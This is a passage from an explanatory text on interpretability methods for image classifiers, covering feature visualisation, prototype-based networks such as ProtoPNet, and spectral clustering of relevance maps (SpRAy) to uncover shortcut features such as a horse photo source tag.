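$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, if both estimates are accurate, the result is the most likely image of the class. But suppose the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.99 for a patch of grey ripples and 0.90 for an ordinary ship, while the image model rates the ship as 100 times more likely than the ripples. Multiplying the two estimates gives the ship a score about 91 times higher, so the user sees an ordinary ship and does not learn that the network also classifies the ripples as a ship.

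The best strength for the prior therefore depends on the purpose. Montavon and colleagues recommend a weak prior, perhaps one that favours only natural colours, for finding a network's failures. They recommend a stronger one for learning about a class that the network already recognises correctly, so that the prototype stays close to real data.

Since then, methods have tended to use stronger priors. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a picture with a high score for the class. The pictures are realistic, but this realism increases the risk of hiding strange behaviour. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed priors may introduce outside biases, and proposes a method intended to show units inside the network without losing information. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesises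 inputs that activate the internal features of image generators themselves.

### One image for each facet

The search for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ found different prototypes from different starting points. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, use this to show several facets of a class. They record the activations of each of the class's roughly 1,300 training images in a late layer. They place the images on a flat map, with similar activations close together, and divide the map into ten clusters. They then average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and start one search from each average.

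For "grocery store", the synthesised images showed rows of different kinds of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop front from the car park. For "bell pepper", they showed red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. The colours were more natural than in earlier images, probably because each search no longer had to combine several facets.

Some of this variety may come from the training images rather than the network. The researchers used smoothing and small random shifts but no penalty on pixel values. If the colour of a pepper made no difference to the score, nothing in the search would change it, so red and green averages would keep their colours. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by hand, so ten images don't imply ten decision strategies.

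A result that differs from its starting image is more informative. Searches that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole ones. The network may ignore the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that most searches end at them. The paper leaves both possibilities open. For some neurons inside the network, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck both led to what looked like a yellow dog. This resembles the two-feature example, where every start leads to (1, 1).

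*Feature Visualization* synthesises several images at once, without starting from training images, and rewards them for differing from each other. The varied images for one neuron, some without eyes, suggested that it responded mainly to fur texture rather than to the tops of dogs' heads, as it had seemed to. Photographs that activated the neuron confirmed this for the most part, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture. Rewarding difference can also introduce unrelated details, so the varied images need to be checked against such photographs.

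### Arms on dumbbells

The best-known discovery from synthesised images is in *Inceptionism*, where Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) found that every dumbbell they synthesised had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it.

The search for the dumbbell image started from noise, so something in the network's response must have favoured arms. A photograph of a weightlifter could not have shown this, because it contains the arm whether or not the arm affects the score. But the synthesised image does not show how much the network depends on arms. A network that needed both the dumbbell and the arm would produce such images, and so would one that treated the arm as slight extra evidence. Testing the network on images of a dumbbell lying on the floor and an arm holding nothing would distinguish the two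 cases.

The argument is weaker when a generator produces the image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained an image of a lawn mower on grass and took the grass as evidence that the neuron responds to it. But the generator may have added the grass because lawn mowers usually stand on grass in photographs.

They made a more convincing discovery with a network that recognises human activities in videos. The videos they synthesised for it jumped abruptly from frame to frame, which suggested that the network ignored the order of the frames. They tested this hypothesis by shuffling the frames of a real video, and the network's output did not substantially change.

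### Real images help people more

An explanation of a network should help people predict what the network will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested whether reference images help people predict the activations of filters inside an ImageNet network. Participants saw reference images for a filter, either synthesised by the method of *Feature Visualization* or chosen from real photographs. They then said which of two new photographs would activate the filter strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

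| Reference images | Participants | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly and weakly activating, nine of each | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Strongly and weakly activating, nine of each | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating | 23 | about 65% | 73% |

The synthesised images contained useful information. In the first experiment, participants without any reference images did little better than guessing. But real photographs, included only as a simple baseline, helped more in every condition. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. People with experience of such networks did no better than others.

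The comparison may seem to favour real reference images, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want explanations of how networks respond to natural images. That is a fair answer for most uses, but not for studying how a network behaves on unusual inputs, where a synthesised image might reveal more.

The study made the task as easy as possible by using photographs with extremely high or low activations, so the scores are close to an upper limit. It also tested filters rather than whole classes, and only one synthesis method. Later methods may do better. *VITAL* (2025) replaces hand-made priors with a procedure that matches the distribution of features in real images, and it reports two user studies in which people found its results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. However, those studies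 measured how well the images conveyed given labels or pictures, which does not show whether the images help people predict the network's answers.

### What a maximum leaves open

A synthesised image can get a high score for "cat" while producing different activations in the network from a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this by comparing activations layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthesised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third.

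Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture. But the difference extended to layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the synthesised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. They also showed that anyone who can alter a network can make it produce misleading images.

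Their theoretical argument applies even if the search works perfectly. Suppose a user knows the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, and the two scores themselves. Can the user predict the score of a new input? Let both features lie between 0 and 1, and let the score be

$$f(x) = a x_1 + (1 - a) x_2$$

for some unknown $a$ between 0 and 1. Whatever $a$ is, the highest score is 1, at (1, 1), and the lowest is 0, at (0, 0). But the score of (1, 0) is $a$, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. The user cannot even tell whether it is closer to the highest score or the lowest. With a single feature, by contrast, the two extremes would fix the whole line.

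Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting the score of an input from the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. Knowing that the function is convex, or that it always rises with its inputs, doesn't help.

The theorem concerns the maximum of the score alone, while real methods also use a penalty. In the example just given, a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ would make the prototype $(a,\ 1 - a)$, which gives the weights exactly. But this works only because the score is linear. The prototype $(1, 0)$ fits both $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and a score that ignores $x_2$, and these give opposite answers for $(0, 1)$.

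The images can still be useful, even though the result rules out a guarantee. Borowski's participants predicted activations well above chance, presumably because trained networks are more regular than the worst cases in the proof and because people already know what objects look like. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using synthesised images to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods, including real examples. They argue that to get explanations with guarantees, researchers must either move away from maximisation or build networks whose structure is simple enough to make the images reliable.

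## Prototypical parts built into a bird classifier

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), which identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes taken from training photographs, such as the head of one particular sparrow. The network cannot classify a photograph without making these comparisons, whereas a synthesised image can show what a finished network responds to but is never used in classification. Rudin, the critic of surrogate models, is a co-author.

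### From a photograph to a score

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image network, such as VGG16 or ResNet-34. They turn a photograph 224 pixels wide and high into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, each with a vector $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 activations. A prototype is a vector $p$ of the same length. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance $d^2 = \lVert z - p \rVert^2$ at all 49 positions and converts it into a similarity:

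$$s = \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2. It falls to about 4.6 when $d^2$ is 0.01, 0.69 when $d^2$ is 1, and 0.1 when $d^2$ is 10. Very close matches therefore count for much more than moderately close ones.

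The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype, which measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the photograph. It discards the position, so it cannot represent that a head is above a wing. A bird with its parts rearranged, like the Picasso faces, could in principle score as high as a real one.

Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head of its own species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If these were the only two prototypes, the scores with the starting weights would be:

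- clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23
- Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The full network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, so 2,000 in all.

### Learning the prototypes

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages, which they can repeat. In the first stage, the network learns its features and prototypes together by minimising

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

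The clustering term, Clst, takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, then averages this over all the photographs. The separation term, Sep, does the same for prototypes of the wrong species and negates the result. Suppose the smallest squared distance from any patch of a woodpecker photograph is 0.2 to a woodpecker prototype and 0.9 to a prototype of another species. The photograph then contributes 0.2 to the average for Clst and −0.9 to the one for Sep. Training lowers both terms by pulling patches towards prototypes of their own species and pushing them away from those of other species.

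The clustering term only requires one prototype to be close to one patch, so it doesn't make the ten prototypes of a species differ from each other. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes without further constraints drift towards the single most distinctive region. Chen and colleagues' own examples seem to show this. The three prototypes closest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings, and the three closest to a cardinal are all heads. Ten similar heads would be a poor description of the cardinal but might still describe the network well if it uses only the head.

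After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that need not correspond to any image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest vector from any training photograph of its species, so that people can look at the patch it came from. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it does not change a correct answer that leads the runner-up by at least

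$$2 \times 10 \times \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and limits how far the prototypes may move. This margin is always more than 13.8, while a perfect match with one prototype is worth only about 9.2. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for close decisions, which are the likeliest to change.

The third stage keeps the features and prototypes fixed and adjusts the weights. A penalty pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted fewer explanations of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one". In the sparrow example, if those weights reached zero and the others stayed at 1, the two scores would become 3.954 and 1.447.

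### Accuracy, and which network the prototypes explain

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 bird photographs. They cropped every photograph around the bird, including the test photographs. The accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Convolutional layers from | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
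| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and the two VGG networks were more accurate with them. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect.

The prototypes and their weights are the same for every photograph, so they form a global explanation that lists the parts for each species and how much each part counts. Comparing one photograph with this list gives a local explanation. For example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one prototype, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to another. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a similar explanation in words: the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and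 wing bars look like those of a prototypical one.

ProtoPNet's class score is exactly the weighted sum of the similarities, and there is no second model, so fidelity doesn't need to be checked. Deleting one of its prototypes changes the scores directly, whereas all of MMD-critic's prototypes could be removed without changing any classifier's answers.

The prototypes do not explain an ordinary network trained on the same birds. The clustering and separation terms alter the features throughout the convolutional layers. With ResNet-34, the two networks' accuracies differ by 3.1 points, so they must give different answers for at least 3.1% of the test photographs. Chen and colleagues point out that prototypes found by picking the patches that most activate the ordinary network's filters would take no part in its calculations, so explanations based on them might not be faithful.

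Even ProtoPNet's explanation is exact only for the last steps of the computation. The convolutional layers determine which patches are close to which prototypes, and the list of prototypes does not show how. A user who reads "this looks like that" has to assume that the network's measure of similarity roughly matches a person's.

### Similarity to the network and to people

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, split this assumption into two parts: patches that the network scores as similar should look similar to people, and the network should score patches as similar if they look similar to people. They and later Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that the first part can fail, because someone trying to deceive such a network can make it match things that look nothing alike to a person.

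The second point can fail by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random. People can barely see the difference, and it could arise unintentionally if photographs of different classes came from different sources. The researchers then took compressed test photographs of these species that the network classified correctly and gave it the uncompressed versions. The similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and accuracy fell too.

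The network had therefore learned to treat traces of compression as evidence for those species, which is Clever Hans behaviour. Its explanations did not reveal this. They showed one bird's head beside another's, so a user would naturally conclude that the network had recognised the head.

Because Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the compression themselves, the experiment does not show that ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs depend on it. They urge caution but accept that prototypes are often useful. They also found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, made the networks more robust but less accurate. They worry most about medical images, where people are worse at noticing an odd explanation.

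Baniecki and Biecek add another concern, visual confirmation bias. When people see two patches side by side and are told they are alike, they tend to find a resemblance. If so, errors in ProtoPNet's explanations are hard to notice because of the same format that makes the explanations easy to read.

### What 950 people made of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured this tendency with 950 participants from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, 50 in each of 19 studies. It compared ProtoPNet's explanations with three other kinds. GradCAM makes heatmaps for an ordinary network. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoTree, a successor of ProtoPNet, arranges prototypes in a decision tree, with a yes-or-no comparison at each branch.

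In the first task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four different answers and picked the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names to keep participants from relying on their knowledge of birds. The table gives the results for birds, and its last column covers only photographs that the networks had classified correctly.

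| Explanation | Correct answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations misled people least often, but participants still believed more than half of its wrong answers. In the second task, they did much better than chance with ProtoPNet, though worse than with GradCAM's heatmaps, which don't use prototypes.

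After pilot studies, the researchers removed most of the technical details from ProtoPNet's explanations and showed participants mainly the matching pairs of patches. The network chooses a species by adding up its weighted similarities, but participants had to choose by eye. The study is a fair test of whether "this looks like that" is convincing without the numbers, but it is a harsh test of the complete explanation, which participants did not see.

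An explanation can also be entirely accurate about the network and still lead people to trust a wrong answer. When a network mistakes one sparrow for another, it has usually found a strong match with the wrong species, and a faithful explanation will show that match. The participants' trust in wrong answers shows that the explanations are a poor guide to whether the network is right, but it doesn't show whether they describe the network's reasons correctly.

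The researchers tested this more directly by asking participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no relationship with the network's own similarities (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, where a strong negative value would have indicated agreement, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks. Neither was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people and the network judge similarity differently. But the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, imply that each correlation was based on about ten data points, presumably one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few points, even a moderate relationship would probably not reach significance, so the evidence of a difference is much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

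Despite this, people liked having explanations. Across the studies, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. Few ProtoPNet users would therefore object to losing 3.5 points of accuracy, but the first task suggests that part of what they would get in exchange is misplaced confidence.

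### Is the evidence inside the box?

To show where a match is, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. Each position in the grid corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. But in a deep network, the vector at one position can depend on pixels far outside its square, sometimes on the whole image.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this by changing only pixels outside the box. For each bird photograph, they searched for the small changes that would most reduce the similarity to the best-matching prototype. The similarity fell by 23.7% on average, so it depended partly on pixels outside the box.

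They also tried two remedies, masking and an alignment penalty. Masking covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns to work from small regions. The alignment penalty penalises any change in the similarities when an image passes through the network a second time with everything outside the matched region hidden.

| ProtoPNet trained with | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before changes | Accuracy after changes |
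|---|---|---|---|
| no remedy | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| masking | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| masking and alignment penalty | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Masking alone removed most of the problem and made the network more accurate. The choice of similarity measure also seems to matter, because TesNet, a related network that projects patches onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances, lost only 3.4% without any remedy.

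A search for the worst small change shows only whether outside pixels can affect a match. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measures how much of the match normally comes from them in vision transformers, whose patches share information. The paper tests several transformer-based classifiers that explain their answers by image regions, making each network process every such region on its own, with the other patches removed. Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell by 40 points for a transformer version of ProtoPNet and by 82 points, to near chance, for ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet.

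Some of this fall may be because the networks had never processed isolated regions during training, but retraining their last layers on such regions recovered only part of the accuracy. In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the image's average colour and found that the part still received 75–95% of its original evidence in existing models. That evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photograph. A low score on Sacha and colleagues' benchmark is therefore not enough to show that the evidence is local. *ProtoQuant* (2026) reports that similarity fell by only 0.07% in its own transformer version, and suggests that the transformer's stable global attention is the likely reason.

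Tomczyk and colleagues propose their own model, which divides the object into six parts and processes each separately. The class score is the sum of a term for each part and a term for each pair of parts. They designed the model to pass their test, so its success was expected. More usefully, its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the others.

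The box can also be in the wrong place. *This looks more like that* (2021) replaces the enlarged grid with a relevance map, which uses LRP to trace the similarity to one prototype back to the pixels. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues compared the two in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) by deleting the pixels that each marked as most important, up to 2% of the image. On car photographs, an average of 88% of the similarity remained after deleting the pixels marked by ProtoPNet's enlarged grid, compared with 68% for the relevance map, so the relevance map was better at finding the pixels that the similarity depended on.

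The difference affects what people conclude about the model. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of its most important pixels were on the bird. They found that 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes were background according to the enlarged grid, which would suggest that the network relies on the background to recognise birds, but only 0.5% were according to the relevance maps. The figures for a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 layers were 2.0% and 1.3%, probably because its photographs were cropped and contained little background.

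### Describing and correcting prototypes

Relevance maps don't show whether the network matched two heads by colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a description to each prototype. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, the method changes the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of an image and records how much the similarity to each prototype changes. Suppose a similarity of 4 drops to 1 when the hue changes and to 3.8 when the shape does. The description would then list colour as important for this prototype and shape as unimportant.

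This is better evidence than a caption because it measures the network's response. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, warns that when a language model describes a prototype, the words reflect what that model detects in the patch and may have nothing to do with the classifier. Like rules built from a fixed list of concepts, the measured descriptions cover only the properties that somebody thought to test. Compression is not one of the five properties tested, so a prototype that depended on it could still receive a sensible description in terms of colour and texture.

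Showing several patches for each prototype also narrows down what the prototype responds to. Chen and colleagues did this for three prototypes and found heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and feet of gulls. They report that the closest patches to a prototype generally have the same meaning, and that prototypes whose closest patches come from a mix of species usually show background and can be removed automatically.

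Later measurements are less favourable. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same labelled body part across test photographs of its species, and stability measures whether it still does so after small changes to the photographs. *OPAL* (2026) lists ProtoPNet at 28.3 out of 100 for consistency and 56.7 for stability on CUB-200-2011. If a prototype matches a head in one photograph and a wing in the next, showing the user a single example patch will be misleading, but showing ten would reveal the inconsistency.

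PIP-Net, another successor, is designed to prevent such mismatches during training. According to Baniecki and Biecek, it learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations, which is meant to bring its measure of similarity closer to a person's. The network should also learn to ignore compression, but only if someone thinks to include it among the alterations.

Users can also correct the prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents YoursProtoP, which lets people split a prototype that mixes several things. On computer-generated birds, one prototype responded both to a red wing with a leg and to a leg alone, and YoursProtoP split it into two consistent prototypes. Such a correction changes the classifier, whereas the constraint Finzel and colleagues put on Aleph changed only the rules.

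This is an advantage of building the explanation into the model, but people can correct only the faults they notice. A user who reviewed the prototypes from the compression experiment would have seen nothing wrong with the bird heads and left them alone.

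## Clusters of relevance maps: the horse classifier that read a source tag

A fault that is easy to miss in a single explanation may stand out when many explanations are compared. SpRAy clusters relevance maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of hundreds of separate maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed it while comparing two image classifiers, one of which recognised many horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph.

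### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

Both classifiers recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used as a standard benchmark. The older design, a Fisher vector classifier, describes small patches of a grey-scale photograph by their edges, compares these descriptions with a vocabulary of 256 typical patches, and summarises the result as a long list of numbers. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these numbers. The list has separate entries for the whole photograph, each of three strips and each of four quarters, so the weights can favour a pattern that appears in one quarter.

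The other classifier is a deep convolutional network. It had already learned from ImageNet before the researchers adapted it to the PASCAL classes.

They compared the two by average precision. In its simplest form, this means ranking the test images by their score for "horse", going down the list, noting at each real horse what share of the images so far are horses, and averaging those shares. If the only three horses are in places 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92. The table gives results for some of the classes as percentages.

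| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The Fisher vector classifier performs as well as the network on horses but far worse on dogs and sheep, so someone looking for its faults would probably start with those two classes. But its heatmaps for many horse photographs placed most of the relevance on a source tag in the bottom left corner, while the network's heatmaps placed it on the horse and rider. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade without anyone noticing the tags.

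To test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The classifier then failed to recognise the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's prediction or heatmap. The researchers also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the tag, it labelled the picture "horse".

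These edits cover only a few photographs, but a comparison across the test set is consistent with them. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. The network did about equally well on both, which suggests that the tagged photographs, which come from one website, are not easier in general.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network's earlier training on ImageNet kept it from relying on the tag. ImageNet includes classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", so the network could already recognise horse-like animals and would have gained little from using the tag. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the small PASCAL collection.

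### From heatmaps to a graph

Looking at individual heatmaps is an unreliable way to find such a feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a heatmap can look sensible just because that image lacks the artefact. If a fifth of the images have it, someone who inspects five at random has about a one in three chance of missing it. If only one image in a hundred has it, the chance of missing it is still over a third after a hundred heatmaps.

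SpRAy looks at all of them together:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Build a graph that links similar maps.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph, and look for a large jump between one and the next.
5. Use the eigenvectors to divide the maps into groups, and show the groups to a person.

For step 2, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a 20 × 20 grid and summed the relevance in each cell, which leaves 400 numbers per image. Shrinking the maps speeds up the calculation and makes it less sensitive to small shifts. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave much the same groups.

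Step 3 links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images (about 6 for 300 images). Two maps $i$ and $j$ have similarity $w_{ij} = 1$ if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Using the actual distances between neighbours instead of ones and zeros made little difference.

The similarities form a matrix $W$. The degree of a map, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, is its total similarity to the others, and $D$ is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian and its normalised version are

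$$L = D - W \qquad\qquad L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2}\, L\, D^{-1/2}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. To see what they have to do with groups, suppose we give each map $i$ a number $v_i$. Then

$$v^{\top} L\, v = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

Each eigenvalue measures how much the numbers we assign to similar maps differ. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 because we can give every map the same number. If the graph has two parts with no links between them, we can give each part its own number and linked maps will still match, so a second eigenvalue is also 0. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate parts. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to 0. A few small eigenvalues followed by a jump,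 called the eigengap, therefore indicate a group structure.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the normalised version, which divides out the degrees, because it makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes of different sizes. They don't say why they chose spectral clustering over simpler methods, but Delzer and Bender suggest that one reason may be that it can find groups of irregular shape. It can follow a chain of neighbours along a curved group, whereas a method that assigns each point to the nearest centre would split the group.

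### Six maps in two groups

Suppose there are six maps in two groups of three. Maps in the same group have similarity 1, and maps in different groups have similarity 0.1. Each map's degree, the sum of its similarities to the other maps, is then 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3.

If the maps in one group are given the number 1 and those in the other −1, only the nine pairs between the groups add to the weighted sum of squared differences. Each adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, for a total of 3.6. Dividing by the sum of the six squared numbers, which is 6, gives 0.6, and dividing that by the degree gives an eigenvalue of 0.26.

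Splitting a group gives a much larger penalty. If one map gets 1, another in its group gets −1 and the rest get 0, the penalty is 6.6. Dividing by the sum of squares, which is 2, and then by the degree gives 1.43. There are four independent ways to split the groups like this, so the six eigenvalues are 0, 0.26 and four of 1.43. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups.

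The first two eigenvectors also give each map a pair of coordinates. Apart from scale, these are (1, 1) for the first group and (1, −1) for the second, so any ordinary clustering method can separate the two groups.

The jump depends on how different the groups are:

| Similarity between groups | Eigenvalues | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, then four of 1.50 | after the second |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.26, then four of 1.43 | after the second |
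| 0.5 | 0, 0.86, then four of 1.29 | after the first |

In the last row, maps in the same group are still twice as similar as maps in different groups, but the eigenvalues now suggest a single group. With six maps arranged like this, the change happens once the similarity between groups exceeds one third.

Lapuschkin and colleagues show the same effect with simulated points scattered around four centres. With little scatter, four eigenvalues are exactly zero. With twice as much, those four are slightly above zero, but the jump to the fifth is still clear. With four times as much, the points overlap and there is no clear jump.

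### Four ways of finding a horse

When the researchers applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector classifier's maps for "horse", the eigenvalues had jumps after the third and the fourth. They identified four strategies:

- relevance on a horse and its rider
- relevance on the source tag in upright photographs
- relevance on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding events
- relevance on the source tag in wide photographs

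For the deep network, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, so its maps for the same photographs formed a single group.

The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so this result tests SpRAy on a case with a known answer. Ranking all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue puts "horse" first for the Fisher vector classifier, so somebody who knew nothing about the tag would have inspected the right class first.

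"Boat" came second, well ahead of "car" in third. The heatmaps for boats had most of their relevance on the water at the bottom of the picture. Boats below the horizon counted as evidence against the class, apparently because they covered some of the water. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck.

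The evidence for the hurdle strategy is weaker than the evidence for the tag, because the researchers did not remove hurdles from photographs or add them to others, which would have shown whether either classifier relied on them. Both classifiers did seem to do better on photographs with hurdles than on those without. This fits the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, but the network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees instead of the hurdle. Photographs with hurdles tend to show horses from the front, in a tall and narrow pose, which may have made them easy for the network.

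### The aeroplanes and the padding

SpRAy also revealed a previously unknown fault, this time in the deep network. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had several unusually large gaps. One small group of maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image, where there was no aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

The edges came from how they prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square images, so they shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, then filled the missing area by repeating the pixels at the border. A photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3 becomes 256 × 192, which leaves 32 rows to fill at the top and 32 at the bottom. The network then receives the central 227 × 227 pixels, which include about 17 of the filled rows at each end. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, these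 rows are usually plain blue.

To test whether the network used this padding, the researchers prepared the images in five other ways. In four, they filled the missing area with a mirror image of the photograph, sky blue, a random colour or random noise. In the fifth, they cropped the photograph to a square so that it needed no padding. For photographs of aeroplanes, all five lowered the average score for "aeroplane", with noise lowering it most and sky blue least.

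Random noise is unlike anything in the training images and might lower the score for any class, so the noise result proves little by itself. The photographs without aeroplanes give better evidence. Padding them with a suitable plain colour raised their "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which need it at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where the relevance was mostly at the top and bottom.

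The network used the padding as extra evidence but did not depend on it alone. When noise replaced the plain border of an aeroplane photograph, the relevance on the aeroplane itself stayed almost the same. In the edited horse photograph, by contrast, the tag determined the network's answer.

### Why cluster the maps and not the photographs?

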